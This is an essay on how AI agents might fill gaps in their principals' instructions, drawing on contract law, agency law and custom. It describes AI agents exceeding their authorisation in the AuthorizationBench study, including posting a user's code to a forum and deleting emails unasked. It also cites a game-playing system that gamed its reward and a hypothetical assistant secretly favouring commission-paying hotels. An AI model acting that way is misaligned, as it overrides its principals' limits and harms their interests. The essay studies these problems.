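# Reading Instructions to AI Agents by Community Practice, as Courts Fill Gaps in Contracts

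## Incomplete instructions and incomplete contracts

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Principals mostly instruct these agents in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. Contracts have similar gaps. When a contract does not address some point, judges often settle it by looking at how the parties behaved before and at what people in their trade normally do. Legal scholars and computer scientists have begun to ask whether AI agents could fill gaps in their instructions in a similar way.

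Suppose a restaurant uses an AI agent for purchasing, and the owner types, "Order 50 kg of chicken for Friday." The message specifies the quantity, the kind of meat and the day. It doesn't specify the cut (whole birds, thighs, breast fillets), the grade, the supplier, the maximum price, or what to do if the supplier has only 30 kg or offers turkey instead. The supplier may never offer turkey, but no supplier can fill the order without knowing the cut. A gap is a point that an instruction or contract leaves open and that somebody must settle before anyone can act on it.

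### Why people leave things out

The owner could write a longer message, but no message could cover everything. Economists call the ideal a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons why nobody manages to write one. People cannot imagine every situation that may arise. They cannot describe some of the situations they do imagine without ambiguity, and no court could verify others afterwards. Even when none of these limits applies, drafting the terms may cost more than it is worth. The paper's example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

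The reason for a gap matters a great deal to anyone who has to fill it. Sometimes nobody thought of the point. Omitted terms are the subject of section 204 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential statement of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the section with the official comments, in which the drafters observe that parties who failed to foresee a situation have no expectations about it, so searching for what they meant is fruitless. If disease closes the region's poultry farms on Wednesday, the restaurant's owner has no view for the agent to discover. The agent can only ask what would be reasonable, given that the kitchen has to serve dinner on Friday.

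Probably more often, the owner had a preference but did not bother to write it down, since the restaurant always buys thighs. The task is then to recover that preference, perhaps from earlier orders or from what similar restaurants buy.

People also leave gaps because they disagree. Suppose the chef wants free-range birds, the owner thinks them too expensive, and the two left the grade out of the agent's standing instructions to avoid a quarrel. The Restatement notes that people may avoid a subject because discussing it might be unpleasant or lead to an impasse. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, shows why the ordinary remedy goes wrong here. A landlord and a tenant agree on everything except the rent, and reasonable rents run from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A court that fills the gap in the usual way would choose something like $4,000. But if both sides kept the rent open in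 order to keep a veto over it, neither of them accepted that compromise. Ben-Shahar would instead let either party enforce the lease on the reasonable terms most favourable to the other, so the tenant could hold the landlord to it at $5,000 and the landlord could hold the tenant to it at $3,000. A California court did something close to this in 1961, when it enforced a sale of 16 unspecified acres out of a 450-acre holding, but only for a parcel that the seller would pick.

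That rule requires one party to be suing the other, and a purchasing agent in a kitchen is not in that situation. Ben-Shahar's passing comparison with software fits the agent better. Most settings in a program are preset to suit the average user, but a few have no preset, and the program waits for the user to click one of several buttons. If a kitchen's owner and chef disagree about the grade of chicken, the grade should have no preset.

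Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, likewise distinguishes questions the parties did not foresee from terms they left open on purpose. A reader may be unable to tell which is which. Contracts sometimes include a marker, such as a price "to be agreed", and lawyers can argue about what it implies. But the owner's message reads "50 kg of chicken" whether the owner forgot the grade, thought it obvious or was avoiding an argument.

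### Reading words and supplying terms

Lawyers distinguish interpreting a contract from supplying a term it lacks, though the two are easy to confuse. The Restatement defines interpretation as ascertaining the meaning of a promise or agreement. One of its illustrations concerns a lease of restaurant premises under which the landlord pays for electricity and the tenant for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food". Whether "fuel" covers the electricity that runs the cooker is a question of interpretation, because it concerns the meaning of a word the parties used (in ordinary English it does not). But if a contract for the sale of goods includes no price, American courts will supply "a reasonable price at the time for delivery", even though no word in the contract means that.

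The phrase "for Friday" in the chicken order needs interpretation, because it could mean on Friday morning or in time for Friday's lunch. Interpretation can't determine which supplier to use, because nothing in the order indicates one.

The line between interpreting a contract and supplying a missing term is blurred in practice, because a judge may consult the same background facts for both, and because courts have at times added a term of their own and called it interpretation. The Restatement warns that if interpretation shows the parties agreed nothing on a point, a court should accept that result, even if it could stretch a phrase in the contract to yield an answer. The warning also applies to AI agents. If an agent chose thighs itself but reports "you asked for thighs", the owner loses the chance to notice that there was a choice.

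*Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina appeal that Open Casebook also reprints, depended on the distinction. A developer had promised to develop all of a landowner's lots by a certain date or pay extra rent. By that date one lot had roads, water and sewer lines but no building. The trial judge found that the landowner had understood the clause to require buildings, or at least readiness to begin them, and that the developer had not. He awarded the landowner $93,695.75 on the principle that unclear language counts against whoever drafted it. The appeal court reversed the award. It held that the principle belongs to "construction", which assigns legal effect to words without trying to find out what either party meant. The court added that the principle exists mainly to protect the weaker side in a bargain, whereas these parties were experienced, had equal bargaining power and had negotiated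 the clause together. It sent the case back for the trial court to determine whether either party knew, or had reason to know, what the other understood the clause to mean.

So a court must interpret the contract before section 204 applies, and Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, sets out how much interpretation that requires. In his example, a contract fixes a "base price plus escalation", but the seller has a wholesale price index in mind and the buyer a consumer one. The court looks at what each party had reason to know, how they acted, and how their trade uses the word. It may supply a term of its own only if all of that fails and the parties still meant to be bound. Under older American law, courts often could not take that last step. The first Restatement, of 1932, did not count a bargain that left the price to future agreement as a contract. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC),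 the model statute on which American sales law rests, reversed the presumption, so that a missing price need not defeat a contract the parties meant to make.

### What most parties would have wanted

A term that the law supplies when the parties have not chosen one themselves is a default rule. The usual aim of such rules is to give people what they would have agreed on had they taken the trouble. Where a court can tell what these particular parties would have wanted, Ben-Shahar explains, it can tailor the term to them; where it cannot, it falls back on what would suit most people in their position. (Some scholars also defend penalty defaults, which run against the better-informed party so that this party will speak up.)

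The argument for making the majority's preference the default is that fewer parties then have to write around it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 restaurants that order "chicken" want thighs and 20 want whole birds. With thighs as the default, 20 owners have to type an extra line, instead of 80 with whole birds. More generally, if a share *p* of the parties want a given term and each of the others spends effort *c* writing around it, making it the default takes (1 − *p*)*c* effort per contract on average, which is lowest for the most popular term. This calculation assumes that everyone in the minority knows the default and bothers to change it. An owner who doesn't know that "chicken" means thighs receives the wrong delivery, and if that does far more harm than typing a line, the most popular term may no longer be the least burdensome default.

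Some gaps have no majority answer of this sort. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that a price divides money between two sides, so no single figure is best for both. He suggests that the term used to fill the gap should reflect their relative bargaining strength. This applies to the deal between the restaurant and its supplier. It matters much less between the restaurant and its own purchasing agent, which has no share of the money, so the price limit missing from the owner's message depends on the owner's budget.

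Default rules have another limit that bears directly on community practice, meaning what members of a trade, profession, workplace or online project regularly do. Schwartz and Scott (2020), who are sceptical of the long effort by academics and lawyers to write default terms for commerce at large, observe that a judge-made rule must suit very different trades if many parties are to accept it. The rule that measures a buyer's or seller's damages by the difference between the contract price and the market price does suit them, because a court needs to know only the two prices. No comparable rule exists for cuts of meat. A default general enough for all of commerce therefore helps little with the points the chicken order leaves open, and whoever fills them needs to know about restaurants.

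The Restatement treats what the parties would have wanted as only one factor. Where there was in fact no agreement, it holds that the court should supply a term that fits "community standards of fairness and policy" instead of modelling a negotiation that never took place. What the parties would have wanted can differ from what the community considers fair. For example, most restaurants, if asked, might like an agent that cancels an order with a supplier at the last minute whenever a cheaper offer turns up, but suppliers would hardly call that fair.

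Speidel complained that the drafters set this target but gave no method for reaching it. A court must identify the relevant community, find the standards that govern similar problems there and check that they are fair. Section 204 and its comments do not specify who has to prove the standard, whether it is a question of law or of fact, or how to collect the evidence. He feared that the norms judges found this way might "rise no higher than the morals of the marketplace". The same objection applies to any developer who simply tells an AI agent to do what is customary.

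### The robot and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, applied these ideas to AI. They argue that a reward function, the formula a designer uses to score a system's actions during training, is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Designers fail to think of every circumstance, decide that further specification is not worth the engineering effort, or want something that nobody yet knows how to express in a form a machine can learn from. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to score by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, and therefore as a problem to plan for rather than a sign of careless work.

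Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on accidents in AI systems. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. The written terms, they explain, were never her whole contract. She knows that she may lose pay, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind if she breaks the vase, because she works among people who have courts and customs for deciding whether a mover did wrong. This "normative social order", in their phrase, completes the contract. It also limits what the employer can read into the contract. For example, she need not finish the job if he locks her out.

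They want an AI that can read and predict how the community at hand would judge an action, whatever its norms are, and count predicted condemnation against the action. They explicitly reject programming a community's norms and values into the machine, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase may be sacred, and the patients themselves may believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. They also distinguish this approach from the more familiar research goal of learning a user's preferences, since a norm is a lasting pattern in a group rather than something that belongs to one person.

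They call it a conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need such outside resources, and they acknowledge that the analogy is weak in one place, because designers and machines do not bargain. Some explanations of contractual silence depend on bargaining, for example when one party hides what it knows to get a better deal, and these apply less readily to machines. The penalties that discipline a human worker don't transfer easily to a machine either, which is why they look for a substitute in the way people internalise shame and guilt. The lack of bargaining also removes one reason for holding a party to custom. Two merchants who both know the practice of their trade and don't object to it have, in a sense, agreed to it, but the purchasing agent has made no such agreement. If trade practice should govern the chicken order, the reason must be what the owner expects and how the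 agent's choices affect suppliers and diners.

### Legal alignment

The 2018 argument concerned reward functions, but most people now direct AI agents in ordinary language. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) moved from reward functions to such instructions. In its thought experiment, a client tells an AI adviser to optimise her wealth for retirement, and it gambles because the riskiest strategy has the highest expected return. The designers change the goal to maximising the probability that she reaches a minimum comfortable sum. The next version makes her rich on paper, in assets that she cannot sell without destroying their value. Nay proposes putting a legal standard into the instruction, such as a fiduciary's duty to act loyally in the client's interest, because generations of court decisions have defined that standard in more detail than any prompt could. He tested whether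 language models understood it with questions built from US court opinions. A GPT-3 model from 2020 scored 27%, worse than guessing, and OpenAI's newest model of January 2023 scored 78%. Those models are long out of date, and a model that recognises loyalty in a court opinion may not act loyally with a client's money. A companion article, *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), widened the proposal to legal interpretation and contract drafting in general.

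Work of this kind is now called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Gillian Hadfield, defines it as the design of AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Regulation, by contrast, places duties on the companies that build and use the systems. The survey divides the research into three pathways. In the first, an AI system obeys the content of the law, as when a coding agent checks the licence of a photograph before putting it on a website. In the second, it uses lawyers' methods for reading unclear texts, for instance when its system prompt reads only "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account. In the third, its designers copy legal structures, above all agency law, the rules on what one person may do on another's behalf.

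Filling the gaps in an instruction from community practice belongs mainly with the borrowed methods, and it fits awkwardly with the survey's main argument for using law. Kolt and colleagues value law because, in a democracy, it comes from public and accountable institutions, unlike the specifications that AI companies write for themselves. Trade practice doesn't come from such institutions. No legislature decided which cut a restaurant means by "chicken", and the diners and farmers affected by the custom may have had no say in it. Kolt and colleagues do leave room for other sources, since they describe law as a lower bound that leaves much that matters unaddressed. Above that bound, custom can fill gaps because of what the owner and the supplier expect of each other, but being common doesn't justify a kitchen habit that breaks food-safety law.

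## What an agent may do without being told

A court that fills a gap in a contract has to be fair to both sides of a bargain. The restaurant's owner and the purchasing agent have no such bargain, because the agent works for the owner and takes the owner's direction. Agency law is therefore a closer model than contract law for many gaps in instructions.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. The agent must then act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the task. DeMott, who led the drafting of that Restatement, describes an agent in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute who decides what would be best. The principal can give new instructions at any time, and the agent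 must follow the principal's wishes as they stand when the agent acts.

Suppose the owner asks for the chicken on Monday and a burst pipe closes the kitchen on Wednesday. If the agent has already placed the order, the supplier can probably hold the restaurant to it. If the agent has not yet ordered and knows about the pipe, it should not order. Under the Restatement, a human agent's authority ends once the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

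Boeglin (2026) points out in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that the previous Restatement of Agency, from 1958, applies the ordinary rules of contract interpretation to an agent's authority, except where the duty of loyalty requires something else. The exception matters for vague words. A supplier may be free to ship the cheapest birds that the word "chicken" covers, but a purchasing agent who knows that the owner wants better ones is not allowed to buy them.

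### What counts as permission

Authority is the range of actions the principal has permitted the agent to take. In law, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the principal wants the action. The principal's private wish therefore gives the agent no authority, and neither does the agent's sincere but unreasonable guess.

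Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints for students, explains when a reading is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Only if the agent doesn't know does the test become how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context. So if the restaurant's past orders make clear that the owner means thighs, it doesn't matter that other restaurants mean whole birds. (The UCC's ranking of evidence has a similar preference for the particular parties over their trade.)

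The agent must also interpret the principal's objectives reasonably, which can be hard when they are unclear. In Boeglin's example, a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best room left costs $1,000, but an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis costs far less. The user may gladly pay $1,000 to attend the race but not to visit an aunt. Boeglin argues that the assistant should start from the plain meaning of the instruction and its context. It should not replace the user's stated wishes with its own view of the user's interests, because agency law rarely lets human agents do that.

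Under section 2.02 an agent may go beyond the principal's words and take steps that are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Lawyers call this implied authority. In Open Casebook's examples, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, and a mechanic asked to repair brakes may pick up a half-inch socket without separate permission but may not open a laboratory to develop new brakes. The 1958 Restatement, which Boeglin quotes, explicitly includes acts that "usually accompany" the authorised one. This makes custom relevant, since only someone who knows the trade can tell what usually accompanies a task. Under the same Restatement, however, authorising particular acts tends to show that the principal did not intend a more general authority.

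An agent can bind the person it works for through small acts that are part of its job. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, in which homeowners hired roofers who ordered, opened and installed shingles from packages with the manufacturer's terms printed on the outside. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners, even though they had never seen the packages. In another case, which Open Casebook uses as an exercise, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. Opening the packages was part of putting on a roof, but the hospital form had nothing to do with taxes or estates. When a supplier's website requires an AI agent to click "I agree", the same question arises of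 whether accepting the terms is part of the agent's job.

### When the agent reads the instruction wrongly

A reasonable reading of an instruction can still be wrong, and somebody then has to bear the loss. Justice Bouck's 1935 opinion for the Supreme Court of Colorado in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* dealt with this problem. A Wyoming lender had used a Colorado company and its manager, B. T. Smith, to find borrowers and clear earlier claims on their property. One applicant, May Ball, wanted $3,000. Her property was subject to back taxes and to city charges for paving and a storm sewer, which were payable in instalments.

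The lender sent a cheque for $551.60 and wrote that it "should pay in full the City improvement taxes" as well as $114.90 in delinquent taxes. Smith paid the delinquent taxes but only the current instalments of the paving and sewer charges. The borrower later defaulted, and the foreclosure left the lender more than $1,000 short. The lender sued Smith and his company for $427.62. The trial judge directed the jury to find for the lender, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment and ordered judgment for Smith and the company.

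Bouck found the instructions ambiguous because the cheque could not cover everything on the lender's list. Colorado law required anyone redeeming the property from an earlier tax sale to pay the following years' taxes too, which brought that item alone to $421.72. Smith had also written to the lender's side more than once that he would pay the charges falling due in 1931, and nobody had corrected him. His reading matched business practice in Colorado. Bouck observed that it would be unusual there to require payment of instalments before they were due.

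The lender does seem to have meant something else. Ball's application listed unpaid balances of $345.84 for paving and $90.86 for the sewer. Together with the $114.90, these come to exactly $551.60. Apparently the lender had worked out what it would cost to clear everything but overlooked the later taxes. Smith still owed nothing, because an agent who follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of an ambiguous order is not liable to the principal.

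Even with that protection, an agent may not pick whichever reading is convenient. Boeglin cites a comment in the 1958 Restatement that an agent who should realise an instruction has conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act before clearing up the conflict. Smith had stated his reading in advance, giving the lender months to object. A purchasing agent could do the same in one line, such as "I'm about to order thighs because the last ten orders were for thighs."

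### Whether the model fits a machine

The Colorado rule determines which of two parties loses money. An AI agent has no money, so a loss from its mistakes stays with the owner unless some other rule moves it to the company that built or runs the system. Critics can also point out that the Restatement's definition of agency requires the agent's consent, and that its rule on who can serve as an agent refers to persons. As DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, a human agent who goes beyond the principal's permission must compensate the principal for the loss. An AI agent can't pay compensation, and nobody can sue it or hold it to a duty of loyalty.

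Boeglin accepts all of this as a description of current law, but replies that law can guide behavior as well as settle disputes. Developers can train a system to predict where a human agent's authority would end and to stop there, whatever the system's legal status. They can also copy the law's tests for when an agency relationship begins. If a user asks Google's assistant Gemini for good holiday spots in Puerto Rico, Gemini resembles a stranger giving an opinion and owes the user no special loyalty. If it then negotiates a hotel price and handles the payment, Boeglin thinks it should behave as the user's agent.

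A related objection is that agency law assumes human psychology. Human agents must avoid conflicts of interest because they are tempted to help themselves, and a machine may have no such temptation. Boeglin answers that its developer may, and could make the machine secretly favor hotels that pay the developer a commission. He has a weaker answer to the legal scholar Julie Cohen. Writing about companies that process personal data, she argued that fiduciary relationships require people who can know one another, which automation at scale makes impossible. Boeglin concedes that such arguments are hard to dismiss and that some rules may not carry over to machines.

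Noam Kolt, who led the legal-alignment survey, is more doubtful about remedies. His article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems, such as how much discretion an agent should have and what it knows that its principal doesn't. He expects the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement to work poorly on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), are more optimistic. AI agents act through interfaces with other software that can block an unwanted action before it happens, and Desai and Riedl think this may control AI agents better than legal rules control human ones. They reject legal personhood for AI agents and hold people responsible for what the systems do.

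The disagreement is mostly about enforcement. It doesn't show that a machine would be wrong to ask what a reasonable person in its position would take the principal to want. But the objection does weaken the case for giving AI agents as much room for judgement as the law gives human agents. Human agents have that room partly because they must pay if they go too far. An AI agent with the same room puts only other people's money at risk, so it should have less.

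### Custom about method and custom about permission

The difference matters most for custom, because custom can be used in two ways to read an instruction. It can settle how to carry out a task the principal has plainly permitted. The lender told Smith to pay the charges on the property, and Colorado practice helped show which instalments that meant. Likewise, restaurant custom may show which cut the owner wants. Custom can also be used to enlarge what the agent may do. Perhaps restaurant buyers usually accept a substitute when the supplier runs out, or sign up for a discount scheme that shares the restaurant's sales figures, but the owner mentioned neither.

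Human agents can rely on custom for both purposes, within limits. DeMott notes that a commodity broker's contract with a client may implicitly include the rules and customs of the exchange where the broker trades. The client has hired someone to trade there and can expect the broker to trade as others do. This justification rests on the client's expectations, so it fails when the client doesn't know about the practice. If agents in some industry customarily sell their own goods to their clients, a principal who hires one without knowing of the custom has not consented to it. Under the Restatement, a principal's consent to disloyal conduct counts only if the agent has dealt fairly and disclosed the material facts, and the consent covers a specific act or a specified type of act.

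Custom can also bind the principal to outsiders without changing what the agent may do. If restaurant buyers normally have power to accept substitutes, a supplier who doesn't know about the owner's private ban may be able to make the owner pay for the turkey. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The ban still applies between owner and buyer, and a human buyer who ignored it would have to compensate the owner for the loss. An AI agent that studied only which deals suppliers and courts treat as binding would mistake the power to commit the owner for permission to do so.

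### How often AI agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often AI agents go beyond what their instructions permit. They collected 44 real cases of such behaviour from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would go beyond the instruction. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare.

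In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way it posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account. It would still pass a test of whether it solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it step by step). The simulated environment never blocked the forbidden action, but the agent could always finish the task without it. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. It was 19.1% among completed runs, so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed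 within bounds.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But individual models differed. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. Longer reasoning may help a model notice a limit, but it may also help the model find a reason the limit doesn't apply.

In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included a vague instruction, a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and a bystander who described the forbidden action as reasonable or socially expected. The bystander was appealing to custom but had no right to give permission. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had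 overstepped outside the laboratory, treating routine instructions as permission for things nobody had asked them to do.

The agents could also question a user simulated by another AI model, which refused any forbidden action the agent proposed but gave no unprompted warnings. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and field, but asking may not be the cause, because a model that is being careful may both ask more and overstep less. The agent asked the user something in 313 of the overstepping runs, but in 214 of these (68.4%) it asked only after it had overstepped. A real user might also be asleep or approve a request without reading it, so Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats asking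 as a remedy.

The benchmark is also limited as a test of custom, because it counts only the forbidden actions on each task's list and its simulated workplaces cannot reproduce all the informal permissions of a real one. A model judged the runs and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100. In one disagreement, a user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human reviewer counted this as exceeding the instruction, and the model did not. Custom could matter here, because a booking agent might well expect the city along with the date, but the user may have had a reason to withhold the ticket tiers.

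### When custom may widen permission

A complete ban on inferring permission from custom would be too strict, even though an agent that oversteps in a fifth of its tasks judges its own permissions poorly and giving it another argument for acting seems unwise. Suppose the owner asked for 50 kg of chicken and named no supplier. The first supplier has only 30 kg, and restaurant buyers in the area routinely get the rest from a second wholesaler at about the same price. Buying the other 20 kg there serves the instruction, and an owner who knows the trade would expect it.

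The relevant practice is what principals of the same kind usually leave to their agents, not what they do themselves. Programmers post code and error messages on forums every day, but they post as themselves, after deciding what to reveal. An agent might conclude that posting is a normal part of fixing a program, but the habit doesn't show that programmers let assistants post in their names. Zhang and colleagues open with a milder example, in which Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some of them itself. Emily lost nothing important, and most people delete old promotions without thinking about it. But she had asked for suggestions, and what people do with their own inboxes is no evidence that she wanted more.

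That practice is still new for AI agents. An AI agent could look instead at what owners leave to human buyers, but an owner may trust a buyer who has held the job for ten years with decisions she would not leave to software, partly because the buyer can lose the job. So the agent should give less weight to evidence from human practice, and the worse a mistake would be, the less weight it should give. The agent may order the missing 20 kg if the owner can cancel the order that afternoon, but it should not sign a year's contract with the second wholesaler, even if most human buyers in the city have authority to sign one.

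## Finding the gap and reading the rest of the instruction

Before an agent relies on custom, it has to know that its instruction doesn't settle the point. A detail that seems to be missing may appear later in the instruction or follow from the rest of it. Courts have the same problem with contracts, and whether a judge finds a gap depends partly on how much evidence the judge is willing to consider.

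### Plain meaning and outside evidence

American courts ask which terms belong to a contract and then what those terms mean. Under the parol evidence rule, if two parties put their complete agreement into a final document, neither can later rely on an earlier spoken or written promise that the document leaves out. When interpreting the terms, a court that follows the plain meaning rule will not hear evidence that the parties meant something else by a word that is clear in ordinary English.

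*Contract Interpretation Redux* (Schwartz and Scott, 2010) describes a hard and a soft version of the parol evidence rule. New York courts apply the hard version. They treat a merger clause, a common term declaring that the document is the whole agreement, as almost conclusive. Without such a clause, they presume that a contract is complete if it looks complete. California courts apply the soft version and will hear outside evidence that the parties never meant the document to be complete, even if it has a merger clause. Scott's 2009 survey of recent decisions counted 38 states that keep mainly to the text and nine that readily admit evidence of context. The law in the remaining states was unclear.

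In one of their examples, a contract obliges a buyer to take "a minimum of 2000 units", and the buyer refuses to take more than 1000. Under the ordinary meaning of "minimum", this is a breach. The buyer offers to prove that people in the industry treat a "minimum" as an estimate and expect to renegotiate it if circumstances change. A court that follows the plain meaning rule will not hear this evidence and will find that the contract settles the quantity. A court that does hear it may conclude that the contract left open what happens when demand falls. Under the UCC, courts should take the second approach for sales of goods.

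So evidence from outside a text can reveal a gap as well as fill one. Whoever sets up an AI agent decides how much of that evidence it sees. An agent that sees only the owner's message will find the cut missing, but one that can also search last year's orders may find that the cut was never in doubt. It may also find a question that isn't apparent from the message, for instance if the owner has always cancelled the Friday order in holiday weeks and this is one of them.

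### Necessary terms and reasonable ones

English courts apply strict tests before they add a term to a contract. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) traces these tests to two cases. *The Moorcock* (1889) concerned a contract to rent a berth at a wharf. The court held the wharf's owner to an unwritten duty to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, because the deal would not have worked without that duty. In *Shirlaw v. Southern Foundries* (1939), the court imagined an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest an extra term. If the parties would have silenced him with a testy "Oh, of course!", the term belongs in the contract.

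The leading modern decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015). Marks and Spencer rented four floors of a London building and paid the rent on each lease quarterly in advance. The rent on the lease that the court examined was £919,800 a year. That lease allowed Marks and Spencer to leave early, on 24 January 2012, if it owed no rent on that date and paid a further £919,800. It gave notice, paid the full quarter's rent due on 25 December, paid the extra sum and left. It then asked for two months' rent back because the last instalment covered the period up to 24 March, but the lease did not provide for a refund.

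The trial judge awarded a refund, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal. A judge may add a term only if the contract needs it to work as a business arrangement, or if it is so obvious that it goes without saying. A refund looks fair, but a term does not qualify just because it is fair and the parties would have accepted it if somebody had suggested it. The lease worked without a refund. The law was also well settled that tenants cannot recover part of the rent they have paid in advance, so the court would not assume that the parties to a full, professionally drafted lease had intended otherwise.

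Fenwick Elliott's note on *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas* lists five conditions that the court drew on from a 1977 case. The new term must be reasonable and equitable, necessary to make the contract effective, obvious, capable of clear expression, and consistent with the express terms. A reasonable term can still fail, because necessity is a separate condition. But *Marks and Spencer* does not require absolute necessity. Lord Neuberger, who wrote the leading judgment, thought it might be more helpful to ask whether the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without the term.

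A 2009 opinion by Lord Hoffmann had seemed to replace these tests with the question of what a reasonable reader would take the contract to mean. Ashfords' *Supreme Court restates the law on implied terms* explains that Lord Neuberger accepted that formula only if the reasonable reader would also find the term obvious or necessary. McCunn's *Belize It or Not* (2016) criticises the court for returning to the traditional tests and for treating adding terms as separate from interpreting the contract.

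The stricter test suits AI agents because an agent can almost always think of an addition that its principal would probably welcome. The restaurant's owner might be glad if the purchasing agent also ordered parsley or booked the same delivery for next week. Both additions are reasonable, but only the choice of cut is necessary to fill the order. American law also has a threshold, as section 204 of the Restatement applies only when the missing term is essential to determining the parties' rights. The court then supplies a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. An agent could likewise use necessity to decide whether to add anything, and then reasonableness to decide what to add.

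### The case for keeping to the text

Schwartz and Scott are the best-known defenders of formalism, the view that courts should enforce the written terms and admit little outside evidence. They accept that a court with more evidence will probably read a contract more accurately, but they object that accuracy is expensive and that the parties pay for it, first when they draft the contract and again if they go to trial. They argue that firms know better than judges how much accuracy is worth to them, so courts should follow the firms' instructions about what evidence to consider. If a contract contains no such instructions, they think the court should read the whole document, the court papers, an account of what each side did and a dictionary, and should normally exclude negotiations, earlier dealings and custom.

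Schwartz and Scott argue that most firms would choose this rule. A profit-maximising firm cares much more about the average result of its disputes than about how widely the results vary. If courts that keep to the text are right on average, paying for a full trial to reduce the remaining errors is not worth the money. They make an exception for high-stakes contracts, such as a new form that a firm expects to use widely.

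Critics object that a court that is right only on average will tempt people to cheat. Schwartz and Scott answer with an example. A buyer values a building at 120, the builder can put it up for 80, and they agree on a price of 100. The court reads the contract correctly 55% of the time, asks too little of the builder 22.5% of the time and too much 22.5% of the time. A builder who does the job properly gains 20 unless the court asks too much, in which case she loses 20. Her expected gain is 0.775 × 20 − 0.225 × 20 = 11. If she puts up an inferior building for 40, she gains 60 when the court asks too little and loses 20 otherwise, so her expected gain is 0.225 × 60 − 0.775 × 20 = −2. So even a barely accurate court can make doing the job properly the better choice, as long as it errs equally often in both directions.

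Some evidence suggests that firms prefer formalism. In a study of 2,865 contracts by Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller, the parties chose New York law in 46% and California law in fewer than 8%, although California had more of the contracting firms than any state except New York. Lisa Bernstein's studies of merchants' associations also found formal rules in their private courts. The contract figures are hard to interpret, because a firm may choose New York law for the state's experienced commercial judges or because everybody's lawyers know it.

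### Words and their setting

According to Schwartz and Sepe (2024), courts that keep to the text expect to preserve the deal and make outcomes predictable, while courts that also look at the setting, called contextualists, expect to learn more about the parties from a wider range of evidence. Many contextualists go further and argue that words have no meaning apart from the setting in which people use them, so there is no bare text to keep to. "Chicken" in an order to a poultry farm, for example, might mean live birds. The California Supreme Court held in 1968 that "rational interpretation requires at least a preliminary consideration of all credible evidence" of what the parties intended.

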